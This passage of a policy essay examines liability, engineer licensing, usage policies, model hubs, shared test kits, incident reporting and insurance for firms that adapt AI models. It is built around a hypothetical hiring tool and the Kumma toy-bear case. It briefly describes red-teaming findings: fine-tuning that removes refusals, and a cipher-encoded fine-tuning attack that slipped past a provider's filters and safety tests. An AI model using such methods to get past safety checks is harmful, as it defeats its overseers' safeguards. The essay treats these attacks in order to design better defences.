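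The case against wider developer liability is stronger when the developer has released the model's weights, because the developer would have to pay for harm caused by strangers' decisions or stop releasing models. Limiting liability to the user could make the user pay for others' decisions, since the user may have given a reasonable instruction to a model that a developer or fine-tuner had made unsafe.

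### Liability for fine-tuners

Most of this debate is about developers and users, and leaves out the fine-tuners between them. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning changes what a model does and how risky it is, and that the law is wrong to treat it as ordinary use. Zhang would make fine-tuners liable according to how much control they have. They would owe a duty of care for as long as the tuned model is in use, be separately responsible for their training data, and have to disclose risks and keep records.

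Zhang also proposes an objective standard of foreseeability for new capabilities that fine-tuning brings out. Fine-tuners would be responsible for what a competent person would have foreseen, so a firm could not benefit from having no specialists, as it might have under Colorado's original AI law. A judge could reasonably expect any fine-tuner to know that training can weaken refusals and to test for it. It would be unfair to expect a fine-tuner to predict emergent misalignment from a particular set of examples, since researchers can't yet do that reliably.

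The separate liability for data would fit version C, where the hiring firm chose to train the model on recruiters' past decisions, but not version A, where the firm supplies no training data. The duty to keep records could make the biggest practical difference for products outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, such as a fine-tuned chatbot for teenagers. A court can order a company to hand over its safety tests only if the company ran them and kept the results.

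## Would licensing AI engineers reach the people who adapt models?

A court can act only after someone has been harmed, and by then the firm responsible may have no records or money. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes acting earlier by requiring people to have a licence to build commercial AI products, much as they need one to practise medicine.

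### What Sharma proposes

A new federal board would issue the licences and decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model counts, but leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the result does. The board could create several grades of licence, or later open some tasks to unlicensed people.

*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes that accredited universities train the engineers. Very few AI degrees now require courses in safety, security or ethics, and Sharma wants all of them to. The licensing board would decide whether candidates also needed to pass an exam or work for some years before being licensed. Professional bodies would write detailed technical and ethical standards, modeled on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing.

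Engineers would discipline one another. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for instance, never checked training data for bias, and a tribunal could fine the engineer, withdraw their licence or order them to take further training. Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and no contract could exclude their claim.

Because large teams build many AI products, Sharma wants one person to be responsible for each product. The precedent comes from the 1981 collapse of a walkway at a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the walkway that someone else was managing, and argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and found that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it.

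Academic researchers and volunteers on open-source projects would need no licence. Sharma compares them to medical researchers, who don't treat the public.

Sharma accepts that a profession can shut out newcomers and protect its own members. American doctors have used their control of licensing boards to keep doctors scarce, and the boards often lack the money to discipline bad doctors. Half the new board's members would therefore be people who don't practise AI engineering. The board would have ample funds and a transparent disciplinary process, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. Competition law would offer a further check if the board tried to keep people out unfairly.

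### Why license engineers?

Sharma argues in a 2023 article that engineers have more control over how AI is built than anyone else involved. Company boards decide what they want, but don't have the expertise to know whether it is feasible or wise. Officials can order a developer to attack its own model to find weaknesses, but they can't specify what a good attack looks like, because that keeps changing.

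A licence would also give engineers a reason to refuse bad instructions. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean committing malpractice, and Sharma expects AI companies to face the same limit. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, so they would have a financial reason not to give such instructions. Fordham's news site was still promoting the idea in October 2026 with *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), which describes an ethics code that would help developers resist pressure for profit.

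This argument suits an employee of a model developer, who may have to resist pressure from managers. At the twelve-person firm with the applicant-ranking tool, the engineer may also own the business, and a licence doesn't remove an owner's incentive to make a sale.

Sharma's best evidence that engineers' competence matters comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months and hospitals began using some of them. One review examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers blamed basic errors in training and testing the tools. A licensing exam could cover such errors, but some of the people who made them were researchers, who might well have passed it or might not have needed a licence until somebody sold the tool.

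### When should courts defer to a profession?

The malpractice part of the plan relies on the customary care standard. *Software as a Profession* (2020), by the legal scholar Bryan Choi, sets out a theory of when courts should use it. His summary in Communications of the ACM, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, gives the example of a home inspector who follows the industry's checklist and misses a fault. A jury may decide that the checklist was inadequate. Under the customary care standard, which applies to doctors, a jury can't reject a practice that other doctors accept and may ask only whether the doctor followed one. Professional status therefore reduces courts' scrutiny, although a profession may sometimes expect more of its members than a jury would.

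Choi thinks courts should defer in this way only when the work meets three conditions:

- It requires judgement, because the science is uncertain. Electricians don't qualify, since they largely agree on what is safe.
- It often ends badly even when people do it well. Barbers don't qualify, because they seldom injure anyone.
- Society needs it despite the harm. Keeping tigers is risky and unpredictable, but a government could ban it without much loss.

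Choi thinks judges used the wrong test when they rejected "computer malpractice" because programmers lacked licences and codes of ethics. Neither is among the conditions, and courts began to defer to doctors when medicine had little prestige.

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that conventional software meets all three conditions, because nobody can test every path through a large program, experts disagree about the best methods, and society depends on the results. Choi considers AI a closer case. People who train a model write little new code. They mostly choose from settings that have worked before, and they can measure the result on examples held back from training. A fine-tuner has even fewer choices, because the original developer has already made many of them. But some choices still rest on trial and error, and even competent work causes harm, so Choi found that AI narrowly met the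 conditions about judgement and bad outcomes.

The main obstacle was that society did not yet depend on AI. Choi compared it to flying in the 1930s, when an influential summary of American law classed aviation as ultrahazardous. Aircraft were dangerous, hard to control, and not yet a common or essential way to travel. Airlines and aircraft makers therefore faced strict liability, and Choi favoured strict liability for AI for now. If AI became essential, courts could apply customary care to matters of judgement and ordinary negligence to matters on which experts agree.

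Later that year, Choi moved closer to a negligence approach. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) calls customary care "arguably" a better fit for AI because practices are changing so fast. It recommends strict liability mainly to people who think AI isn't ready for public release.

### Has AI become essential since 2024?

Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed *AI Malpractice* for the online law journal Jotwell, agreed with strict liability for now but found the discussion of essential services "slightly perfunctory". She asked how a court could tell when a service had become essential.

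Some of Choi's evidence is now out of date. Choi took the small number of AI experts as a sign that society did not yet depend on them, citing a 2019 estimate of 22,000 highly trained specialists, or up to 300,000 on a broader count. People now add thousands of models to Hugging Face every day, and OpenAI alone has millions of paying business users.

However, a service can be common without being essential. Choi draws the comparison with doctors and lawyers, whose absence would cause acute hardship. An employer that lost the applicant-ranking tool could go back to reading CVs, but a hospital whose patient alarms relied on AI might be in serious trouble without it. AI's spread has therefore weakened Choi's objection much more for the most widely used models than for most adapted products. Crootof suggests that courts could apply different standards to different kinds of AI work, which would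 allow for this difference.

Sharma replies to Choi that a young field without agreed standards is the kind that needs a profession, because a profession would make its members write them. American medicine started from a worse position. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and kept operating. Sharma thinks that a new standard in court would change little without institutions to support it, and that courts won't apply customary care to an unlicensed occupation anyway. Choi expects courts to recognise the profession first and strong ethical standards to follow.

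Neither order works well for today's adapters, because their customs are poor. If most fine-tuners don't check whether a model still refuses harmful requests, one who skips the check is following custom. Choi notes that customary care still allows liability for obviously unacceptable practices, but a jury might not recognise skipping a safety test as one of them. Crootof sees a similar problem with large developers, since OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it does more than most competitors.

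Ordinary negligence suits adapters better. A jury can judge whether a firm tested its product after changing it. Choi adds that under negligence law an unpaid hobbyist owes the same care as a paid expert, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Customary care does have one advantage for the rejected job applicant, because malpractice claims can cover purely financial losses and ordinary negligence claims usually can't.

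### Who would escape a licence?

Sharma's exemption for open-source work would let most hobbyists avoid the licence, including anyone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for free. Choi suggests that licensing could screen out such people, the "script kiddies" who casually make shoddy or malicious models. But a law that covered them would have to police what people do on their own computers. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, finds Sharma's idea appealing but doubts that it is feasible. One of his readers pointed out that anyone can download a model from anywhere, change it and share it directly with others.

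The twelve-person firm would need a licence because it sells its product. Sharma is concerned about firms like this one, which build on free models but can't afford the expertise to do so responsibly. Probably none of its staff would qualify, so the firm would have to hire a licensed engineer, pay an outside one or close. In version A the firm does no training, so the board would have to decide whether writing instructions for a model counts as engineering. If it does, a huge number of office workers might need a licence. If it doesn't, the firm could avoid the requirement by switching from version B to version A, and its tool would still rank the same applicants.

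Foreign firms could sell the same tool online. A licensing board can't discipline engineers in another country, though a government could forbid employers from buying from unlicensed suppliers. Choi also worries that a licence would shrink the domestic workforce while other countries competed freely, and suggests letting people who already work in AI qualify more easily.

AI agents make it harder to say who the engineer is. Agents like those that Chen and colleagues tested can already choose and carry out further training by themselves. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to fine-tune a hiring model. The agent, not the recruiter, chooses the examples and settings, and the company that supplies the agent may never hear about the job. A rule about who may train models doesn't work here because no person did the training, but a rule that someone must approve the product before anyone sells it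 still could.

Agents may also change how engineers qualify. In *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, Bellack (2026) expects that AI will eliminate the traditional junior engineer and that training will become more like that of licensed professions. But professions such as medicine rely on years of supervised practice, and it isn't clear where future engineers would get that practice if companies stopped hiring juniors.

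### Does licensing improve quality?

Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma admits that some of the requirements are hard to defend. On average, cosmetologists must train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians.

In 2015 the Obama administration reviewed research on occupational licensing and found that stricter licensing went with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. Many of these studies compared stricter rules with looser ones, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an occupation first gets a basic requirement. The evidence is more favourable for licensing in dangerous work. Economists who compared American states and cities between 1900 and 1940 found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by several per cent.

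Sharma argues that the evidence against licensing is too weak to justify abolishing it, and that even its harshest critics accept it for some services whose quality customers can't judge. Employers can't easily judge a hiring tool, which favours a licence. But a tester can check the tool before anyone uses it, whereas a midwife's patients have to rely on the midwife's skill. Licensing the tool's maker is therefore less necessary, and a licence is weaker evidence than a test of the tool itself. Licensing could also make matters worse if higher prices led employers to build their own tools with an AI agent and no outside check.

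### Four things to license

A government could license everyone who builds AI products, or only the person who signs for each product. It could also license firms, or require a licence only for high-risk uses. Each option would miss different people:

| Who or what needs the licence | Who escapes | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every person who builds commercial AI products | Hobbyists, people abroad, and people who leave the work to an agent | A definition of AI engineering, exams for a huge number of people, and a way to find those without a licence |
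| One person who signs for each product | People who give products away, companies that build tools for themselves, and foreign sellers if buyers don't check | A public register of approvals, and signatories who can see test results and refuse to sign |
| The firm | Individuals who publish models for free, and foreign firms if buyers don't check | Regular inspections, and the power to stop a firm from trading |
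| High-risk uses only | Makers of any harmful product whose use isn't on the list | A clear list of uses, and checks on the organisations that use the products |

Licensing only signatories would require far fewer qualified people. People add roughly 2,500 models to Hugging Face each day. If one in a hundred ends up in a commercial product, that makes 25 products a day, or about 9,100 a year. If a signatory needs two days to check each product and works 220 days a year, 83 signatories could check them all. If every product needed a check each month, it would take about 1,000. The one-in-a-hundred share is a guess, and products that never appear on Hugging Face would add to the total. But even 20,000 signatories would be a small fraction of the adapters. Unless a law required the signature, engineers would have little reason to qualify, just as they had little reason to take the American software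 exam.

It is less clear what the signature would guarantee. The engineer in Kansas City could have checked the drawings. A signatory for an adapted model often can't inspect its weights or see the original training data, so even a careful one could vouch only for how the finished tool performed in tests. The firm would also choose and pay the signatory, so it might look for the least demanding one.

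Licensing the firm avoids having to decide who did the engineering, because the firm answers for its product whether an employee or an agent trained the model. Sharma objects that this would strengthen the largest companies, whereas engineers with their own licences could leave to start competitors. This objection is serious if the licence is expensive.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Under its model bill, a state would license companies to provide medical care through AI, sometimes without a human supervising each case. A company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its AI did at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Earlier versions of the bill failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

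If the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the bill automatically gives the company a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An understaffed agency would then be licensing companies it had never examined, and it would be most likely to fall behind when many small firms applied at once.

Other American bills apply existing professional licences to AI. A New York bill would stop chatbots from giving advice that only licensed professionals may give, such as legal or medical advice, according to *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession* by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators. Users harmed by relying on such advice could sue, even if the chatbot had told them it was an AI. The compliance company Global Relay explains that the company that offers the chatbot to users would be liable, not the model's developer. A New Hampshire bill, described in BillTrack50's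 *NH SB640*, would ban the use of AI for services that require a professional licence unless a licence holder provides them.

Both bills apply based on what the product does, so an adapter couldn't avoid them by using a different kind of adaptation or an agent. They also put someone with relevant knowledge in charge. A doctor may notice that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose, but probably can't tell whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The bills would not help job applicants, because recruiters generally don't need a licence. The EU's AI Act covers hiring tools but doesn't require a licence.

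A June 2026 discussion draft by members of the US House of Representatives proposes licensing independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). A regulator could supervise a few dozen such organisations much more easily than hundreds of thousands of adapters. But a licensed organisation would improve the hiring tool only if the firm had to use one, could afford it, and asked it to test whether the tool treated applicants unfairly as well as how it handled harmful requests.

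## What can be done without training every adapter?

The twelve-person firm has no safety specialist, but it deals with organisations that have one or could afford one, including the developer, the website where the firm finds its model, and the insurer that might cover its tool. If their specialists did more of the safety work, the firm could sell a safer product without becoming expert itself.

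### Checks on the developer's own servers

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can check the customer's examples before training and the tuned model afterwards. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it ran customers' examples through an automatic filter and a second check by GPT-4. These early checks were weak, since Qi and colleagues removed the model's refusals through the same service within weeks. By 2025 OpenAI also tested each tuned model in more than a dozen categories of harm. If too many answers in one category failed, it blocked the model and told the customer which category.

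The second check is more useful for an honest customer, because harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals while containing nothing a data filter would reject. It is also cheap. A test with 1,600 prompts and answers of about 500 tokens each produces about 800,000 tokens, which costs $8 at $10 per million tokens. Using another model to judge the answers might double the bill. The developer pays up front and can recover the money in its price.

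A determined attacker can pass both checks. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on harmful answers written in a cipher. A filter couldn't read the examples, and the tuned model still refused harmful requests in plain English. When the researchers wrote the requests in the cipher, it acted on 99% of them. The attack takes skill and intent, so it has little bearing on the hiring firm, whose problem is that a refusal test doesn't measure how a tool ranks parents.

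The developer could partly fill that gap. It already holds the firm's old applications, so its software could copy some of them, add a career break or change the applicant's sex in the copies, and report how much the tuned model's scores changed. The firm would still have to decide whether a difference was justified, and it would need a legal basis for letting the developer use applicants' personal data for this.

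With open weights, none of these checks happens automatically. A company that hosts fine-tuning of other developers' models, such as Thinking Machines, could run the checks, but the firm in version C can avoid such hosts by renting ordinary machines.

### Usage policies and the Kumma bear

Developers also control customers' use of their models through usage policies, which forbid certain products and behaviour. They look for violations with automatic classifiers and can close a customer's account. Enforcement takes staff time and loses them some revenue, while a customer whose account is closed may lose its whole product overnight.

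The best-documented case involves Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used a commercial chatbot to talk to children. FoloToy, the Singapore company that sold it, was an integrator, like the hiring firm in version A. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a web page.

On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of the Kumma bear and three other toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Kumma usually changed the subject when a researcher raised a sexual topic early in a conversation. But in conversations lasting up to an hour, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up some itself, including role play between teachers and students. It also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

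All of this happened with GPT-4o. The bear's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, which many news stories mention, came from Mistral Large, another model the researchers had selected. Press accounts tend to confuse the two models. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, also attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral. The difference matters because OpenAI could cut off access only to its own model.

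Both companies had reason to expect the problem. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and FoloToy was selling a toy meant for such conversations. A toy rocket from another integrator, Curio, which lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive children's data, did better and kept refusing even in long conversations. PIRG couldn't establish which model the rocket used, so its better behaviour may have come from the model, from Curio's safeguards or from both.

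Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI about toys. The company pointed to its policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe". It said it gave customers tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether customers had to use the tools. Within a week of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, telling NPR that the developer had violated its policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy took its AI toys off sale and promised a safety audit of all its products.

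The audit lasted a week, and the bear was on sale again by 28 November, according to Malay Mail (2025). FoloToy's web page now offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, and neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. AFP found, however, that FoloToy stated on its website that the bear now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't use, or it may have opened an account under another name, and customers had no way to find out.

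Kumma did become safer. When PIRG tested it again for its November 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension may have helped, but so may the bad publicity, a newer model and the extra filters FoloToy said it had installed. Another company's toy, the Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a detailed review after the first test.

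OpenAI acted quickly once the story was public, but a consumer group testing one toy bear had found a serious violation that OpenAI had either missed in its own monitoring or not acted on. Developers could at least find out who is building products for children. When PIRG signed up for developer access in its March study, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the customer planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

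A developer can easily ask customers what they are building and use the answers to decide which customers to watch more closely. Dishonest customers would lie, but the twelve-person firm would probably say that it was building a hiring tool, and the developer could then send it the right test and instructions. Rules are easy to ignore when the developer doesn't ask such questions. Google forbids the use of its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed they ran on Google's models. In all, the group found more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised leading AI models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

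For open weights, a usage policy is only a licence condition. The developer could sue someone who broke it, but has no account to close. Even a customer using a hosted model can move to another supplier, as FoloToy may have done.

### What a model hub can do

When a model's weights are open, a model hub such as Hugging Face is often the only organisation in contact with both the developer and the fine-tuner. A law could require hubs to label models or remove dangerous ones.

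A useful label would name the parent model, state whether anyone had tested the new version for safety, and warn if its maker had removed the refusals. Uploaders could supply some of this, but the earlier counts of model cards show that they seldom do so voluntarily. The hub could run a standard test itself. At $20 a test, checking all 2,500 or so models that arrive each day would cost about $18 million a year. If the hub tested models only once they reached 200 downloads, which about 14% ever do, the cost would fall to roughly $2.6 million, but the first 200 downloads of each model would be unprotected. These figures show only the rough scale of the cost, because many uploads are not language models and would need other tests. The hub would pay for the testing, and might charge companies that use its commercial services to help cover it.

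Hubs have sometimes removed models. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive forum. Removal works badly if other sites accept the same files. Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Hubs could share digital fingerprints of banned files to identify exact copies, but compressing a model or training it a little further changes the fingerprint.

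Online shops have faced much the same problem with AI toys. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling them. Amazon first replied that sellers had to obey the law. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that ten days later the company had removed toys from at least eight brands and was requiring sellers to get approval in advance. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that Walmart, Target and Macy's had already agreed to withdraw a plush cat that described massacres and rape to NBC's testers.

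So a few gatekeepers can change within days what many small sellers offer. Amazon's action was also crude. It removed toys from Curio and Miko, whose products had refused to answer most of PIRG's dangerous questions in 2025, while the campaign group Fairplay complained that Amazon had missed a few AI toys. In both cases, outsiders had done the testing. A hub can test more easily than a shop because it already holds the model and doesn't have to buy anything.

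A hub's label would help the hiring firm choose a model for version C. It would not describe the tool the firm sold, because the firm would probably never upload its fine-tuned version.

### Tests that a non-specialist can run

Specialists can also write a test once and let many adapters use it. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe how Singapore's government technology agency did this for teams building public chatbots. Their method tests the finished product, including its instructions, documents and filters:

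1. List the harms that matter for this product. The agency chose undesirable content, such as hate speech; specialised advice on law, money or health; and political content. Legal, technical and product staff should all check the list.
2. Write prompts that could cause each harm. They should resemble what real users write, so the agency included Singlish, the local form of English. Some should be direct and others should use known tricks for getting round refusals.
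3. Send every prompt to the product automatically and collect the answers. The tester doesn't need to see the model's weights or the product's code.
4. Have software decide which answers are safe. It may search for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model may act as judge. People should check a sample of its decisions.
5. Calculate the safety score, which is the number of safe answers divided by the number of prompts.

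The agency tried this on two chatbots before their public release. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and turned each into 21 harder ones, for a total of 33,600. Using a language model to judge the responses worked better than the simpler methods, because the two chatbots refused in different ways. The tests revealed risks that the teams could correct before release, and people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them.

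The pilot is encouraging but limited evidence. Goh and colleagues publish no scores, so nobody else can tell how much the chatbots improved, and greater confidence among staff doesn't prove that the product is safer. The pilot shows that product teams can use tests written by a central group, but not that a small firm without such a group could write its own.

The score itself needs care. Suppose a chatbot gives safe answers 95% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of safe answers and wrongly accepts 10% of unsafe ones. The measured score will be

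0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936

or 93.6%. The number of prompts matters too. With 100 prompts, chance alone could easily move a score of 95% by four points, while with 1,600 it would seldom move it by much more than one. Goh and colleagues also warn that a perfect score doesn't mean there is no risk, and that a poor one may be acceptable if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks unlikely. They set no general pass mark.

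Their tests would probably have missed Kumma's worst failure, because they send one message at a time and the bear generally avoided sexual topics at the start of a conversation. The agency planned to add longer conversations later. A shared kit therefore needs specialists to keep updating it as new failures appear, and adapters need to run the current version.

The hiring tool needs a different test, because it gives scores instead of refusals. The firm could score n pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. If s is the standard deviation of the differences in score, which measures how much they vary, the margin of error for the average difference is about

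1.96 × s / √n

With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error is about two points, so the test would usually detect an average penalty of three points or more. It needs only 200 requests to the model, and the results can be analyzed in a spreadsheet. A specialist should write the instructions, because a clumsily inserted career break might change the rankings for some other reason.

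Test kits work equally well with open weights, and several are free, including Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute. Using them mainly takes the adapter's time. But a careless firm doesn't have to run the test or publish a bad result unless a customer or a law requires it. PIRG has urged toy makers to let outside researchers test products before release, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Goh and colleagues warn that good tests for adapters might give developers an excuse to do less testing of their own.

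### Reports that travel back up the chain

If the firm finds that its tool penalises career breaks, other hiring tools built on the same model may have the same fault. A reporting system would let the firm tell the developer, which could look for the cause, correct the model if necessary and warn its other customers. The developer would pay for staff to read the reports. An employer or applicant should also be able to report a fault, because the firm might never notice it.

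A useful report needs the exact model version, the product's instructions, an example of the failure and the harm it caused. Many small firms wouldn't have kept this information, but software can record it automatically. For example, SafeShield, a safety system for small, locally run models, logs each decision to accept a request or release an answer, along with the rule and evidence behind it (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026). Someone investigating a complaint could then see which check had failed.

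Companies often have reasons not to report incidents. A report may help someone sue the firm that sent it, and a developer may not want the public to know how often its models fail. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents involving AI agents (Yildirim, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack, Says It Ignored Warning Signs*). The state still has to prove this. But adapters can't rely on developers for warnings if developers can decide which incidents to disclose.

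American aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and warns the industry of dangers. NASA is not the aviation regulator, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar body for AI could pass reports between companies that don't trust one another. It would have to limit the protection it gives people who report, because a rejected applicant may need the same facts to bring a claim.

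Open weights make warnings harder to deliver. A developer can't contact people it doesn't know, though it can require them to give an email address before downloading, as some developers do on Hugging Face. A hub could also put a warning on the model's page and on the pages of models known to be derived from it. Neither method can make a firm replace a model it has already installed.

### Tested parts and the electrical model

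Electricity is dangerous, yet people with no training use it safely every day. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill founded a testing laboratory in Chicago, later named Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with money from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by bad wiring. The first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring, followed in 1897.

The American electrical safety system divides the skilled work between several groups. Manufacturers pay laboratories to test plugs, cables and appliances, and inspectors return to the factories to check that production hasn't changed. Committees of specialists revise the electrical code every three years. Most states or cities require a licence for wiring other people's buildings, and an inspector may check the work. But nobody needs a licence to plug in a lamp, and many places let homeowners do their own wiring if they get a permit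 and an inspection. Product testing, the code, licences and inspections developed together, so it is hard to say how much each improved safety.

In an AI version, model developers and makers of safety filters would submit their components for testing. Specialists would write instructions for combining them, and only the riskiest products would need an expert's approval. The hiring firm could then choose a tested model and filter and follow the instructions, much as a builder uses approved cable.

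Unlike an electrical cable, which keeps its insulation when someone connects it to a lamp, a model may lose some of its refusals when someone fine-tunes it. UL's mark covers a product as it left the factory, and UL can't vouch for an altered product without examining it again. The same rule would suit fine-tuned models, which would lose their safety mark until the new version passed a test.

An electrician can also tell from a cable's rating, such as 20 amps, how much current it can safely carry. Nobody can yet give a model a rating that predicts how it will behave with whatever instructions and documents it is given, so even the unchanged model in version A needs to be tested as part of the finished tool.

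Filters fit the electrical comparison better, because they are separate from the model's weights. A filter that checks answers will keep working after fine-tuning, much as a circuit breaker still works after someone plugs in a faulty lamp. But the way filters are connected matters. SafeShield uses existing kinds of filter to make four decisions: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release that answer. When Zhou and colleagues kept the filters but stopped passing the evidence gathered earlier to the final check, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

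A small firm could buy good parts and still assemble a bad product, so it needs rules for combining them safely, much as electricians have wiring codes. With open weights, whoever runs the model can also remove the filter. No general-purpose filter would detect an unfair ranking, since each score might look reasonable on its own.

### Would insurers inspect small adapters?

Fire insurers paid for Merrill's laboratory because safer wiring saved them money. AI insurers could have the same motive. They could demand a test before covering a product, charge careless firms more and refuse to cover the worst ones.

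In 2026, some insurers began to exclude AI risks instead. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses in January that exclude generative AI from coverage under general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A small firm may not notice such a clause until it makes a claim.

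Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It first assesses a system, and the policy can pay out if performance later drops well below the assessed level, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. This would suit version A if the developer replaced the model with a worse one. It would be less useful for a tool that had penalised parents from the start, because its performance wouldn't have dropped. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, comes closest to the early UL because it combines a safety standard, regular tests and insurance for AI agents.

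Small adapters are hard to insure because assessing their risk can cost more than the expected claims. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200,000 claim, the expected loss is $2,000. An expert inspection costing $10,000 would be five times that, so no insurer could include one in an affordable premium, but a standard test costing $20 would be affordable. Insurance for small firms therefore depends on someone else writing good tests. It also depends on having enough past claims to show that firms with better scores cause less harm, and few such records exist yet.

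Insurers also worry that many customers could make claims at once. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a $200,000 claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $2 million. If all the firms use one model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault in that model, the average cost is still $2 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $200 million in a year when the fault occurred. It would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge for doing so. The real risk lies between these extremes, because some faults come from the model and others from the adapter.

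The adapter pays the insurance premium and passes some of it on to customers. Employers or the law might have to require firms that couldn't pay a court judgment to buy insurance. An insurer could ask for the same tests in all three versions of the hiring tool, but in version C it could seldom recover money from the developer.

The table applies each measure to the applicant-ranking firm:

| Measure | Who pays first | Version A: written instructions | Version B: hosted fine-tuning | Version C: fine-tuned open weights |
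|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening examples and testing the tuned model | Developer | Not needed, because there is no fine-tuning | Can catch lost refusals; finds unfair rankings only with a special test | Happens only if the firm chooses a host that does it |
| Usage policy and suspension | Developer | Can stop the tool, if someone detects a violation | Can also withdraw the tuned model | A licence condition, with no account to close |
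| Labels and removal by hubs | Hub | No effect | No effect, unless the host takes its models from a hub | Helps the firm choose a model, but doesn't cover its private version |
| Shared test kit | Whoever writes it, then the firm | Can test the whole tool | Can test the whole tool after training | The same, but nobody upstream can check that the firm ran it |
| Incident reports | Developer or a public body | Developer can warn other customers and correct the model | Developer can also examine the training examples | Warnings may not reach the firm, and it must install any correction itself |
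| Tested models and filters | Makers of the components | The model stays unchanged, but the tool still needs a test | The model needs a new test; a separate filter keeps working | The same as B, but the firm can remove the filter |
| Insurance | Firm | Can cover a bad model update | Affordable only if a standard test replaces an expert inspection | The same as B, with little chance of recovering money from the developer |
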